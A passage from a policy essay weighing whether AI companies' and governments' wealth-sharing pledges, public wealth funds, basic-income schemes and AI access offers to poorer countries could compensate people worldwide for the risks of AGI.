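The staff program is further along. When employees pledge shares to charity, Anthropic issues more shares to match them, and about half of the staff take part. The company recorded $541 million in expenses for the program in 2025, according to Token Runner, and $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Other shareholders bear this cost because each new share slightly reduces the value of theirs. The program does transfer wealth, but the employees choose which causes receive it. As far as we know, gifts to malaria prevention and to the San Francisco opera could both be eligible. Employees who pledge shares have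 not agreed to compensate people for the risks of AGI.

Some parts of the announced 20% are much firmer than others. Anthropic has set aside the first 5%, though in a subsidiary that it controls. It has also issued some matching shares and recorded the cost. The founders can still change their minds. The possible 2% additions would come on top of the 20%, and nobody has promised any of them.

### Other developers

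Elon Musk promised in October 2026 to donate some of his shares in SpaceX, which he runs and which develops AI as well as rockets. *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) mentions the pledge in a single sentence and notes that Musk has tended to avoid traditional philanthropy. The donation could be worth more than Anthropic's whole fund, or it could be trivial by Musk's standards, and risk bearers can't rely on it until he says how much he will give and to whom.

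Google DeepMind and Meta appear to have made no comparable promise to share their gains from AI. Meta and Google DeepMind's parent company went public long ago, so they don't face the scrutiny that comes with a first sale of shares. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, does his giving through a limited liability company, the legal form Anthropic chose, but that covers only his own fortune and doesn't commit Meta to anything. If Google or Meta reached AGI first, a pledge by Anthropic would be worth very little, because the profits would go to somebody else.

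This is a general weakness of promises by single companies. A person in Peru is exposed to the risk from all of the developers, but receives a share only if the one that wins has promised to share. OpenAI has proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would avoid this problem by investing in AI growth across many companies, but governments would have to create it.

### How people received the pledges

Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed Anthropic's commitment, partly because he thinks some billionaires have been playing down the importance of giving. He wanted the fund to support existing effective nonprofits, and he warned Anthropic against the arrogance of earlier technology magnates who assumed business success had made them wise about charity. He also found the plan too abstract to judge, and told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that he was "not going to get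 too excited" until there was evidence of what was happening.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of AI companies, was harsher, accusing Anthropic of "playing games" by seeking public favor while it kept control and resisted disclosure. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, thought the announcement showed more of an intention to act later than a present action. Anthropic partly answered him by transferring the shares within a week, but his point still applies to the giving itself, which is what matters to the people who are supposed to benefit.

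Several of the objections concern the legal form. A limited liability company doesn't have to distribute 5% a year as a private foundation does, and it has to disclose less. Anthropic says it chose this form so it could move between different kinds of giving, and that reason has some merit. Mittendorf pointed out that such a company can make payments to individuals that an ordinary charity could not, so a fund that wanted to send money to every risk bearer might need a form like this one. He added that payments outside normal charity fall into a gray area because it is harder to tell how the public benefits. Anthropic gets no immediate tax deduction, which is some evidence that tax was not the main motive.

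A more cynical explanation is that the company wanted to improve its image. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, placed the announcement in the context of increasingly negative public reactions to AI and the approaching share sale. This is probably part of the truth, but $70 billion spent well would do as much good whatever the motive. The trouble with public goodwill as a motive is that the company gets most of it on the day of the announcement, before it has given the money away.

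### Relief, philanthropy or payment for risk?

None of these pledges is offered as compensation for exposing people to danger. OpenAI's 2019 announcement came closest to the idea, but the risk it mentioned was that investors might lose their money. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment because that was "commensurate with the risks in front of us". A year earlier, Bostrom and colleagues had used "commensurate" to describe the share that the little girl in Azerbaijan should get. OpenAI said that it wanted most of the value it created to benefit everyone, but it did not connect anyone's share to the danger they faced.

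The OpenAI Foundation describes its spending as philanthropy, although its work on AI resilience should reduce some of the risk. Anthropic's founders also treat their pledges as philanthropy. Daniela Amodei told Fortune (2026) that giving was built into the way they think the company should be run. Musk's promise looks like philanthropy too. The Anthropic fund is harder to classify because it could give to ordinary charities, but Anthropic's example was relief for workers whose jobs AI makes unstable.

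On Frick's view, it shouldn't matter whether a payment is called charity or compensation, since a dollar of either improves a person's prospects equally. A company may also have sensible reasons to avoid the word "compensation". Lawyers could quote it in court as an admission, and an offer of payment might alarm people, as it may have done in the power-line experiment.

But the purpose of a payment affects who gets it and how much. A donor can support whichever causes seem best, and nobody left out has a complaint. Relief for lost jobs goes to people who have lost jobs. Suppose AI replaces an accountant in Ohio, while a farmer in Malawi keeps her farm. A relief fund would rightly pay only the accountant. But if both of them faced the same chance of dying in a catastrophe, they would have equal claims to compensation for that risk, and the farmer would have received nothing.

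The amounts would differ as well. Relief should roughly match the lost wages, and compensation for risk should depend on how likely the catastrophe is and how much people stand to lose. Anthropic has published no calculation that bases its 5% on either, so the figure seems to be the company's own view of a suitable gift.

In May 2026, Daniela Amodei said she expected Anthropic's success to support "ensuring that everyone around the world gets to share in the prosperity" that AI might create, according to Pollard and Grantham-Philips. A fair exchange would need to give everyone a share. Five months later, Anthropic announced a fund that might explore payments to specific populations.

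## Would a basic income or a public wealth fund reach the people at risk?

The people who run the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's new fund can choose whom to help, and a shopkeeper in Lima has no claim on either. A government could instead take part of AI's gains by law and pay it to everybody, as a universal basic income or as dividends from a public wealth fund. Either would reach people no donor would think to help. But governments mostly pay their own people, and while the leading developers are in the United States, most of the people AGI endangers live elsewhere.

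### Altman's tax on companies and land

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a plan of this kind in *Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021). He argued that AI would shift power from workers to the owners of capital, so governments should tax capital and share out the revenue.

His American Equity Fund would collect 2.5% of the value of every large company each year, in shares, and 2.5% of the value of all privately held land, in cash. Every citizen over 18 would get a yearly payment, partly in dollars and partly in shares. Altman valued American companies at $50 trillion and land at $30 trillion, assumed that both would double in ten years, and took off 15% because the tax itself would lower prices. The fund would then raise

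0.025 × 0.85 × ($100 trillion + $60 trillion) = $3.4 trillion a year,

which is roughly the $13,500 he projected for each of 250 million adults. More than a third of it would come from land, so the payments wouldn't depend entirely on companies doing well.

Altman prefers a tax paid in shares to a tax on profits, because companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them offshore. But the rate is higher than it looks, because if companies paid by issuing new shares equal to 2.5% of the existing ones every year, the original owners would own only about half of the company after 28 years.

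Altman wanted to phase in the tax, with the full rate applying only once the economy had grown by 50%. He also suggested a constitutional amendment to limit the rate, so that voters couldn't keep raising their own payments. He called the plan a conversation starter, and Congress has not enacted anything like it. On a podcast in 2024, he suggested that everyone might instead get a share of a future model's computing power to use, sell or give away.

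### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed something similar but much vaguer, a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth" (quoted in Gardels, *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). The fund would invest in AI companies and in the many other firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Fortune (2026) describes it as a nationally managed fund for Americans.

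OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) doesn't say how much money its proposed public wealth fund would need or who would have to provide it. It proposes that policymakers and AI companies work that out together. On its page for the paper, OpenAI calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". The company received more than 400 responses and has since paid for outside research, but no such fund exists.

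In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company, and that Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same share to a fund like Alaska's. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, OpenAI's 5% would be worth about $42.6 billion. Divided equally, that would be a one-time payment of about $125 per American. A fund that held only this stake and distributed 5% of its value annually would pay each person about $6 a year.

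Even this much is uncertain. Altman said the reports contained many inaccuracies, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) cites a later press report that Altman had privately denied any such plan.

### Sanders's bill for half of the shares

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, had already proposed taking ten times as much. His bill covers companies with at least $200 million in yearly receipts from AI services, data centers, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Each would hand over half of its equity within 90 days, according to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. A company like Google, which earns most of its money outside AI, would have to split off its AI business so that the public got half of only that business.

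In a June press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders estimated that a 5% yearly dividend could pay more than $1,000 to everyone in America. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of 342 million people. Paying that amount would leave none of the dividend for the health care, education and housing that he also wants it to support.

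He adds that if AI shares fell, the companies would bear the losses, not the government. The Treasury would have paid nothing for its shares, but a crash that halved their value would also halve everybody's payment.

Sanders wants the public to have control as well as money. A commission of seven, including one expert in AI safety, would vote the public's shares and could block decisions that hurt Americans. He says the public must be able to slow AI down. His bill is unusual among benefit-sharing schemes because a shareholder with half the votes might reduce the danger.

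Cameron, who writes a policy blog, objects that the fund can't both pay people and keep its influence. Technology companies pay very small cash dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares to raise the money, and it would lose votes with every sale. If the companies paid dividends of 0.5% a year, the fund would have to sell about 4.5% of its shares each year to pay out 5%, and its half of each company would shrink to a quarter in about 15 years, however well the shares did. The conflict is real, but the commission would lose its votes slowly enough to still have most of them if the dangerous years come soon.

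His point about the $7 trillion is stronger, because investors would pay less for shares in a company if the government had just taken half of it to slow it down.

BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists Sanders as the bill's only sponsor and shows no action after 18 June, when he introduced it and the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), it is unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. It will lapse if it isn't enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told Sanders he also wants the public to own equity in AI companies but couldn't support 50%.

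### What the White House has considered

President Trump took up the idea the same week Sanders announced his plan. He told reporters in June that AI companies might give "pieces" of themselves to the American public, and that this would make people rich. Supporters in the industry had stakes of 1% to 5% in mind, according to Axios' *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026) reported that Trump's announcement surprised some of the companies. A source told NOTUS that Anthropic was not discussing equity with the administration.

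Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, noted that the plan had no legal mechanism. Trump had ordered officials in February 2025 to plan a national wealth fund, but Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that an executive order can't create one. Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, quotes DeHaven as saying that no formal fund exists.

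The government has nonetheless bought stakes in as many as thirty companies one at a time, including the chipmaker Intel. Americans don't get a dividend from the Intel stake, so public ownership doesn't by itself give people money. When asked in October whether he would take a share of AI companies in the same way, Trump told TIME, "I might. Maybe I could do that."

### What regular payments do for people

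Researchers have tested regular cash payments in rich and poor countries, and the results give some evidence of what a dividend could be worth to a recipient if one of these schemes started paying.

OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman helped to fund, ran one of the largest American trials. It enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 from low- and moderate-income households in Texas and Illinois. From late 2020 it gave 1,000 of them, chosen at random, $1,000 a month for three years. The other 2,000 got $50 a month as the comparison group.

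In a 2024 working paper, *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported that people who received $1,000 a month worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were two percentage points less likely to have a job or be looking for one. Their income from other sources was about $1,500 a year lower, a real loss but a small one compared with the $12,000 a year they received.

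The health results matter more for compensation. Stress and mental health improved in the first year, then returned to about the comparison group's level. The study found no improvement in physical health, though three years may be too short to detect one in fairly young people. Still, the extra money didn't clearly give these Americans more healthy life, so a cash dividend seems closer to Goodin's Mediterranean cruise, which offers a different good, than to his artificial leg, which helps replace what was lost.

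The charity GiveDirectly has been running a longer trial in rural Kenya since 2018. It randomly divided 295 villages into four groups:

- In 44 villages, every adult gets about $22.50 a month for 12 years.
- In 80 villages, every adult got the same monthly amount for two years.
- In 71 villages, every adult got about $500 at once, roughly what two years of payments add up to.
- In the remaining 100 villages, nobody got anything.

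Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found in *Universal Basic Income: Short-Term Results from a Long-Term Experiment in Kenya* (2023) that, after about two years, people didn't work less overall. Many moved from working for wages to working for themselves, and more businesses opened in the villages with lump sums or 12-year payments than in those with two-year payments.

By then, the two groups with monthly payments had received about the same amount of money and differed mainly in what GiveDirectly had promised them next. Those who expected another ten years of income could take more risks with what they already had, and many pooled their payments in savings clubs to get larger sums to invest. So a promise they trusted did people some good before most of the money arrived. A benefit-sharing pledge might do the same, but only if people believed it as firmly as these villagers believed GiveDirectly,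 which was paying them every month.

Cash can also save lives where people are very poor. In a separate Kenyan experiment, GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,000 poor households. A 2025 working paper, *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, found that deaths before the age of one fell by nearly half among their children. By contrast, $36,000 over three years produced no measurable gain in physical health in Texas. If the aim is to give people more years of life in return for a risk to their lives, this is strong evidence for paying people abroad, because the same money seems to do far more in poor countries.

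These trials can't show what would happen if a government paid everyone permanently, because taxpayers would then have to fund the scheme, wages and rents might adjust, and people might vote differently. Alaska provides better evidence on that question.

### Alaska's dividend

In 1976 Alaskans amended their state constitution to save part of the state's oil income in a permanent fund. The fund invests the money, and since 1982 the state has paid a yearly dividend to nearly every resident, including children. The fund now holds more than $89 billion. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had no overall effect on employment in Alaska, although more people worked part-time.

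Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend has lasted more than forty years, under governors of different parties and through several collapses in the price of oil. A politician who proposed abolishing it would probably lose the next election. A payment that goes to everyone has many defenders, which is a good reason to prefer a universal dividend to a grant program that few voters have heard of.

The amount has been much less secure. In 2016, when low oil prices had left the state with a budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so each person got $1,022 instead of about $2,050. Critics sued, and in 2017 Alaska's supreme court ruled that the state's constitution didn't guarantee the payment. Legislators therefore had to approve the money each year like any other spending, and they have argued about it every year since.

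Alaska's dividend was $1,000 in both 1982 and 2025, but after inflation the later payment was worth about 30% of the earlier one. A 5% payout from the fund, the rate Sanders proposes for his own fund, would come to about $6,000 for each Alaskan. The state keeps most of what it draws from the fund for public services, which may be sensible, but people who had accepted some danger in return for the dividend would have grounds to complain.

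Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's oil fund but not the yearly payments to residents. An AI fund with the same rules could grow for decades while politicians spent the income on other things. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to give each person a legal right to a fixed share of the returns. Even then, a large enough majority could repeal that right, and people abroad would have no vote on the repeal.

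### When AI companies do badly

A dividend from AI shares depends on AI companies making money. If AI disappoints, the payments shrink, though the danger probably shrinks as well. The worse possibility, which a windfall clause also faces, is that AI becomes very powerful but competition keeps its developers' profits low. Workers might then lose their jobs to AI while a fund that owned only AI developers had little to pay them.

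How well a fund would do in this case depends on what it owns. Sanders's would own only AI businesses, so it would do worst. OpenAI's would also hold shares in firms that use AI, so it would collect some of the gains wherever they ended up. Altman's tax on land would help too, because rich people bid up the price of land whichever companies made them rich.

Norway has gone furthest in diversifying. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, reports that its fund manages well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, and has shares in thousands of companies around the world. The fund started with oil, but Norwegians can now benefit from it even when oil does poorly. An AI fund could also diversify by gradually selling AI shares and buying other assets. DeHaven objects that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already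 owned, whereas Sanders would take shares from private investors. This is a fair objection to the tax, but it doesn't apply to shares that companies give voluntarily.

### Would a government restrain a company it partly owns?

Compensation would do people little good if the way of paying it made a catastrophe more likely. DeHaven argues that a government that owns part of the AI companies can't be neutral when it buys from them, taxes them, investigates them or prosecutes them. Suppose every American received $1,000 a year from AI shares, and a new safety law would cut the value of those shares by a third. Supporters of the law would have to explain to voters why it was worth losing $333 each a year.

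This worry is reasonable, but governments already have a financial interest in AI companies. The US government takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, so it loses revenue whenever regulation reduces a company's profits. A 5% stake would add fairly little to that loss. With a dividend, however, voters would see the loss in their own bank accounts.

A large voting stake might even help make AI safer. Sanders's commissioners would have a duty to promote public safety, and they could vote against a reckless launch without waiting for Congress. But they would also have a duty to protect the fund's finances, and nobody knows which they would put first when billions of dollars depended on it. Cameron asks why the government shouldn't just regulate AI directly. The best answer is probably that a shareholder with half of the votes can act within weeks, while a law may take years.

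A small stake is harder to defend on safety grounds because it would give the government very little say over the company. It could still earn the company some goodwill. Tom's Hardware noted that the report of OpenAI's offer came days after Washington had delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model. Semafor's *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (2026) observed that a stake could improve OpenAI's relations with the Trump administration and head off a public backlash. Zuckerman suspects that a fund may simply protect AI companies from regulation and competition.

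The timing proves nothing, because Altman had been pressing the idea on the administration for about a year and in 2021 had proposed a tax payable in shares. The main problem would remain even if OpenAI were completely sincere. If its gift made officials a little more reluctant to delay the next model, everyone would be slightly less protected from a catastrophe, but only Americans would get $6 a year in return.

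To limit this, a government could have an independent body hold the shares, as Norway's central bank does for the country's wealth fund, and keep that body separate from the officials who test and license AI models. It could also accept shares only under a general law that covers every developer. A company would then find it hard to offer a stake as a favor while officials were deciding whether to approve its model.

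### Who gets left out

None of these proposals would pay people abroad. Altman's payments would go to US citizens over 18, OpenAI's to citizens, and Sanders's to "everyone in America". Trump has talked only about the American public.

This fits Sanders's own reasoning badly. He told the Senate that because AI rests on the collective knowledge of humanity, the wealth it generates "must benefit humanity". Peruvian novelists and Kenyan teachers wrote some of what the models learned from, but his bill would pay them nothing. The argument from risk also supports paying people abroad, since an engineered pathogen would spread beyond the United States.

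Foreigners would pay for part of the scheme. A Canadian pension fund with $1 million of shares in an AI company would lose about half of them to the tax, and its members would get no dividend. The bill's summary mentions no exemption for charities, so the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI would fall from 26% to about 13%. The Foundation holds those shares for the benefit of all humanity, and the half it lost would go to a fund for Americans.

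Sharing the same money with the whole world would give each person very little. The table is based on a world population of 8.3 billion and, for the OpenAI stake, an assumed yearly payout of 5%.

| Proposal | Yearly payment per American | Yearly payment per person worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's American Equity Fund | $13,500 (adults only) | About $410 |
| Sanders's fund | About $1,020 | About $42 |
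| A 5% stake in OpenAI | About $6 | About 26 cents |

Whether even the largest of these sums could offset the danger depends on how likely a catastrophe is. But the table shows why American politicians don't propose a global dividend. Under Sanders's bill, sharing the money equally among everyone on Earth would cut each American's payment by about 96%. Americans would more readily accept setting aside a tenth for people abroad, since they would still get about $920 each, but that would provide only about $4.40 a year for each person outside the United States.

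A fund could concentrate its foreign payments on the poorest people instead. About 800 million people live in extreme poverty by the World Bank's measure. If Sanders's $350 billion went only to them, each would get more than $400 a year, which is more than GiveDirectly pays adults in its long-term Kenyan trial. That would probably do more good than any other way of dividing the money. But it would leave out the shopkeeper in Lima, who is in as much danger as anyone and isn't poor enough to qualify.

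One defense of national schemes is that other countries can set up their own, but poor countries have little to invest. Most countries also have no major sovereign wealth fund; the summary of Sanders's bill counts 100 of them in 67 countries. Norwegians already own part of many AI companies through their fund, and since November any government has been able to buy shares in Anthropic, but buying shares at the market price is an investment, not compensation. Peru could tax AI companies' sales there, but it couldn't take half of a company in San Francisco.

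### How a global payment could work

Paying people across the world is difficult but no longer hopeless. GiveDirectly pays people in Kenya through their mobile phones, so villagers without a nearby bank can receive the money. The World Bank's Global Findex 2025 found that 79% of the world's adults had an account with a bank or a mobile money service. About 1.3 billion adults had neither, though roughly 900 million of them had a mobile phone. A fund could reach most adults through existing systems, but would need local agents and cash for many of the rest.

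Paying each person only once is harder, because many poor people have no official identity documents and a fraudster could invent thousands of recipients. Altman co-founded World, formerly called Worldcoin, to deal with this problem. It scans people's irises with a metal sphere to check that nobody signs up twice, and gives them some of its own cryptocurrency. Its founders hoped that it might distribute a basic income funded by AI, but the currency is not a share of any AI company's profits. The scanning has also caused legal trouble. Kenya suspended the project in 2023, and in 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there. People who badly need money may agree to a scan they would otherwise refuse, so a global dividend that required one would raise questions about consent.

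A fund could also send each government an amount based on its country's population and let the government distribute the money. India and Brazil already pay many millions of their citizens directly, and could add an AI dividend to those systems fairly cheaply. But a corrupt government might keep the money, and a hostile one might refuse to pay minorities. International bodies also don't usually divide money by population. When the International Monetary Fund issued $650 billion in reserves to its members in 2021, it divided them roughly by the size of each member's economy, and low-income countries got about $21 billion.

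A workable scheme would probably combine these methods, paying people through trustworthy governments where possible and directly to their phones elsewhere. It might begin in one poor region and expand as the money grew. The Windfall Trust's original plan was similar. GiveDirectly has shown that a charity can make such payments for years in hundreds of villages. The scheme would still need a source of money that belongs to people everywhere, and no government has offered to create one.

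## What have poorer countries been offered?

Poorer countries have mostly been offered access to AI, such as computing power, training and cheap subscriptions, rather than a global dividend. Access could compensate people for risk better than cash if it brought medicine or schooling they couldn't otherwise get, but it could also be little more than a discount on a company's product.

### Chips, models or money

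Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, sort the proposals by what crosses the border.

A rich country or company can share what developers need to build AI, including chips, data and trained engineers. For example, several governments could buy computing power together and let researchers apply for time on it, much as European states share the physics laboratory CERN. In November, participants at a UN summit in Barbados proposed regional pools of this kind, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

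Another option is to share access to finished systems, perhaps by charging less in poorer countries, as Netflix does. In January 2025, ChatGPT's main paid plan cost $20 a month everywhere. That is $240 a year, at least a fifth of the average income in any country the World Bank classes as low-income.

The remaining option is to share money. An international body could buy shares in chipmakers and AI developers and pay out the dividends around the world, like a public wealth fund that isn't tied to one country. Its payments would tend to rise as AI companies grew, which is also when AI would probably disrupt the most jobs.

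The type of benefit affects who gains. A computing pool in Peru would help Peruvian AI developers first, and a shopkeeper in Lima would benefit only if they built something he could use. Cheap subscriptions help people who are online, but about a third of the world's population has no reliable internet connection. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 37% of people were online in 2023. Money is the only one of these benefits that could be useful to nearly everyone exposed to the risk.

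### Why would anyone share?

Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind the calls for sharing. Some people want faster growth in poor countries and help for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Others want those countries to be able to build and regulate AI themselves, described as technological self-determination in the report. The governments that lead in AI also have strategic reasons, since sharing can help them win allies, open markets for their companies and persuade other countries to accept safety rules.

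Compensation for risk is not among these motives. Dennis and colleagues discuss danger at length, but as something that sharing might reduce or increase. They suggest, for instance, that countries could get AI in return for joining a safety agreement, as the American "Atoms for Peace" program once offered civilian nuclear technology. That deal would reward a country for not adding to the danger, but would not compensate it for the danger that others already impose on it. Yet their report accepts many of the premises of the compensation argument, including that AI could do harm across borders and that poorer countries might suffer more because they have less money to respond.

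The omission may just be diplomatic. Few donors want to describe their aid as payment for endangering people. In 2015, rich countries similarly insisted that helping with climate damage implied no liability.

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) defend global sharing on grounds other than compensation for risk. They argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. Their five arguments concern human rights, the duty to do good, the luck of being born in a rich country, the shared knowledge behind every invention, and injustice in the global economy. If they are right, poor people would have a claim to a share even if AGI were perfectly safe.

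If AI developers already owe a farmer in Malawi some of the benefits of AI, they can't also offer those benefits as compensation for the risk. Such a debt would be good for poor countries but awkward for the companies. Similarly, if a man owes his neighbor $100 and then breaks her window, repaying the $100 doesn't pay for the window.

### Five difficulties

Dennis and colleagues set out five difficulties with sharing AI's benefits across borders. One is that sharing may be redundant, because AI spreads without it. People in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 model, and prices were falling fast. In late 2024, having Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet read a million tokens (fragments of words) and write another million cost about $18. That was 9% of a month's economic output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia, but a few more price cuts would make the cost trivial. However,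 a company can't use this argument to claim credit for sharing, because access that people would have got anyway doesn't compensate them for anything.

Sharing may also be very hard to achieve, since somebody has to pay for it and no international court can easily make them. The UN has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in foreign aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 donors exceeded that. Donated equipment also depends on other scarce resources. A university with a thousand new chips needs steady electricity and good engineers, who may leave. Only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had reportedly stayed there as of 2022.

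More troubling, sharing could raise the danger for everyone. If more people have powerful models, more people could misuse them, and nobody can recall a model's files once they are on the internet. Sharing technology could also tighten the race between developers. In the model by Bova and colleagues, a leader that faced a 60% chance of disaster would raise it to 80% by giving away technology worth half of its lead, whereas sharing the winnings would lower it. So it is much safer for a leading developer to give its rivals money than know-how. Giving computing power to a Kenyan hospital is much less worrying, because the hospital isn't in the race.

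Strategic rivalry limits what governments will share. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, with help from Japan and the Netherlands. In January 2025, the United States announced limits on chip sales to most other countries, including nearly all the poorer ones, but withdrew the limits that May.

The last difficulty is coercion, because a country can take back much of what it shares. If Kenya's hospitals came to rely on an American model, a future US president could threaten to cut off access unless Kenya changed its vote at the UN. A leading country could also restrict a technology that was already spreading, then offer to ease the restriction in return for concessions. This seems to me the hardest problem for anyone who thinks access makes the risk fair, because a country that depends on a developer's goodwill is poorly placed to object to the danger the developer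 creates.

### What the United Nations has raised

In September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they asked Secretary-General António Guterres for voluntary ways to finance AI skills and equipment in poorer countries. His 2025 report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, proposes a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion.

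The plan sorts countries into five tiers. Those in tier 0 have weak internet connections, unreliable power and few experts, and most have no national AI strategy. Over two to four years, the fund would help a group of them reach tier 1, where universities or government institutions have some basic computing power and schools or hospitals are trying out AI. This is basic capacity, well short of tier 4, where countries train their own large models. Even if the fund reached $3 billion, it would amount to about 45 cents for each person in low- and middle-income countries.

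All the contributions would be voluntary. One idea is for big technology platforms to donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. To raise $3 billion, they would have to handle $6 trillion in such transactions at the higher rate, or $30 trillion at the lower one. Guterres also suggested selling bonds backed by donors' legally binding pledges, as governments have done for vaccines. That would make the funding much more certain.

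In February 2026, Guterres took his proposal for a fund to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first of the global AI summits in a developing country. He asked for $3 billion, which he called "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company", according to Global Issues' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). Anthropic's public benefit fund holds more than twenty times as much. Dozens of governments endorsed a declaration at the end of the summit, but they did not set up the fund.

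The summit did change what people talked about. *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), by the South Centre, an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, describes the summit as a model for bringing their priorities into global discussions. But in July, the South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) still called for governments to establish the "proposed" fund. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks progress on the compact, lists the first financing milestone, submitting a report, as complete.

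The Barbados summit in November ended with another call for governments, companies and foundations to invest more. Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to raise the money.

Regional plans involve much larger sums. In 2025 a summit on AI in Africa resolved to create a $60 billion fund for the continent. Guterres warned that several such plans had been announced without an identified source of money. He added that even if the African fund covered every country on the continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might still get nothing.

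The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme seem to be further along with their AI 10 Billion Initiative, through which they hope to mobilize $10 billion. Whitehead (2026), in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*, reported in October that they were starting with five countries. They may fall short of the full sum, as international funds often do. The Adaptation Fund for climate change sought at least $300 million in 2025 and got about $135 million in new pledges, according to Devex's *The problem with zombie funds*.

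### China's offers and America's

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025 and launched it in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries (Mills, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, 2026). The same month, Guterres announced at a conference in Shanghai that more than 20 countries, including China, had agreed to contribute to a UN-supported network that would help developing countries with AI (Global Issues, *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens*, 2026). Both are promises, and it is too early to say how much help will follow.

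China has clear strategic reasons for making such offers. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a World Internet Conference paper by a group of mostly Chinese researchers and companies, criticizes unnamed countries for export controls and "technological blockades". This criticism is likely to appeal to poor countries that feel shut out by Washington.

China's most useful contribution so far may have come from its companies, several of which let anyone download their models. A university in Nairobi can run one of DeepSeek's models on its own computers, and nobody in Beijing can switch it off, which largely removes the problem of coercion. But in a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala, the head of the United Nations University, points out that a free license is not the same as real access. The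 data, computers and expertise needed to run a large model well are mostly outside poorer countries.

In 2024 the United States pledged $100 million, through the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, for training and wider access to AI in developing countries. A new administration closed USAID, the main American aid agency, in 2025, so some of that money may never have arrived.

President Trump's policy is mainly to sell American AI abroad. In July 2025 he ordered officials to promote exports of complete AI packages, from chips to applications, with help from government lenders. One of these lenders, the Export-Import Bank, had already authorized nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help countries buy American AI. Such loans may well be useful to buyers, but buyers have to repay them, and much of the point is to win business away from China.

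### Free subscriptions

When Dennis and colleagues wrote their report, no leading developer had cut its subscription prices for poorer countries. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced a cheaper plan, ChatGPT Go, in India for 399 rupees a month, then about $4.60. It later extended the plan to many other countries. For someone earning $1,145 a year, the top of the World Bank's low-income range, a year's subscription at the Indian price would cost about 5% of their income, compared with 21% for the $20-a-month plan.

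In November 2025 OpenAI began giving Indians a free year of ChatGPT Go. Google offered 18 months of its paid Gemini plan to customers of the phone company Jio, and the AI search company Perplexity had made a similar deal with Jio's rival Airtel. These offers were available to potentially hundreds of millions of people within weeks, while the UN was still looking for donors.

The offers are hard to regard as compensation, however. Dennis and colleagues had already suspected that AI companies were selling below cost to win users, and India has more potential users than any other country. The free year was due to end for the first Indian subscribers in November 2026, after which OpenAI could start charging them. Malawi has far fewer potential customers, so companies have less reason to make similar offers there.

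Companies also exclude some countries. In January 2025 OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Iran, Syria or Venezuela, among others. American sanctions and security concerns explain much of this, and OpenAI may have had little choice. But Venezuelans face as much danger from AGI as Indians do, and have done nothing to deserve less compensation.

### The models most worth having

A company can share a model that helps with homework without much worry, but sharing one that can design drugs or break into computers is riskier. Often, the access that would best compensate people for the risk would also increase it the most.

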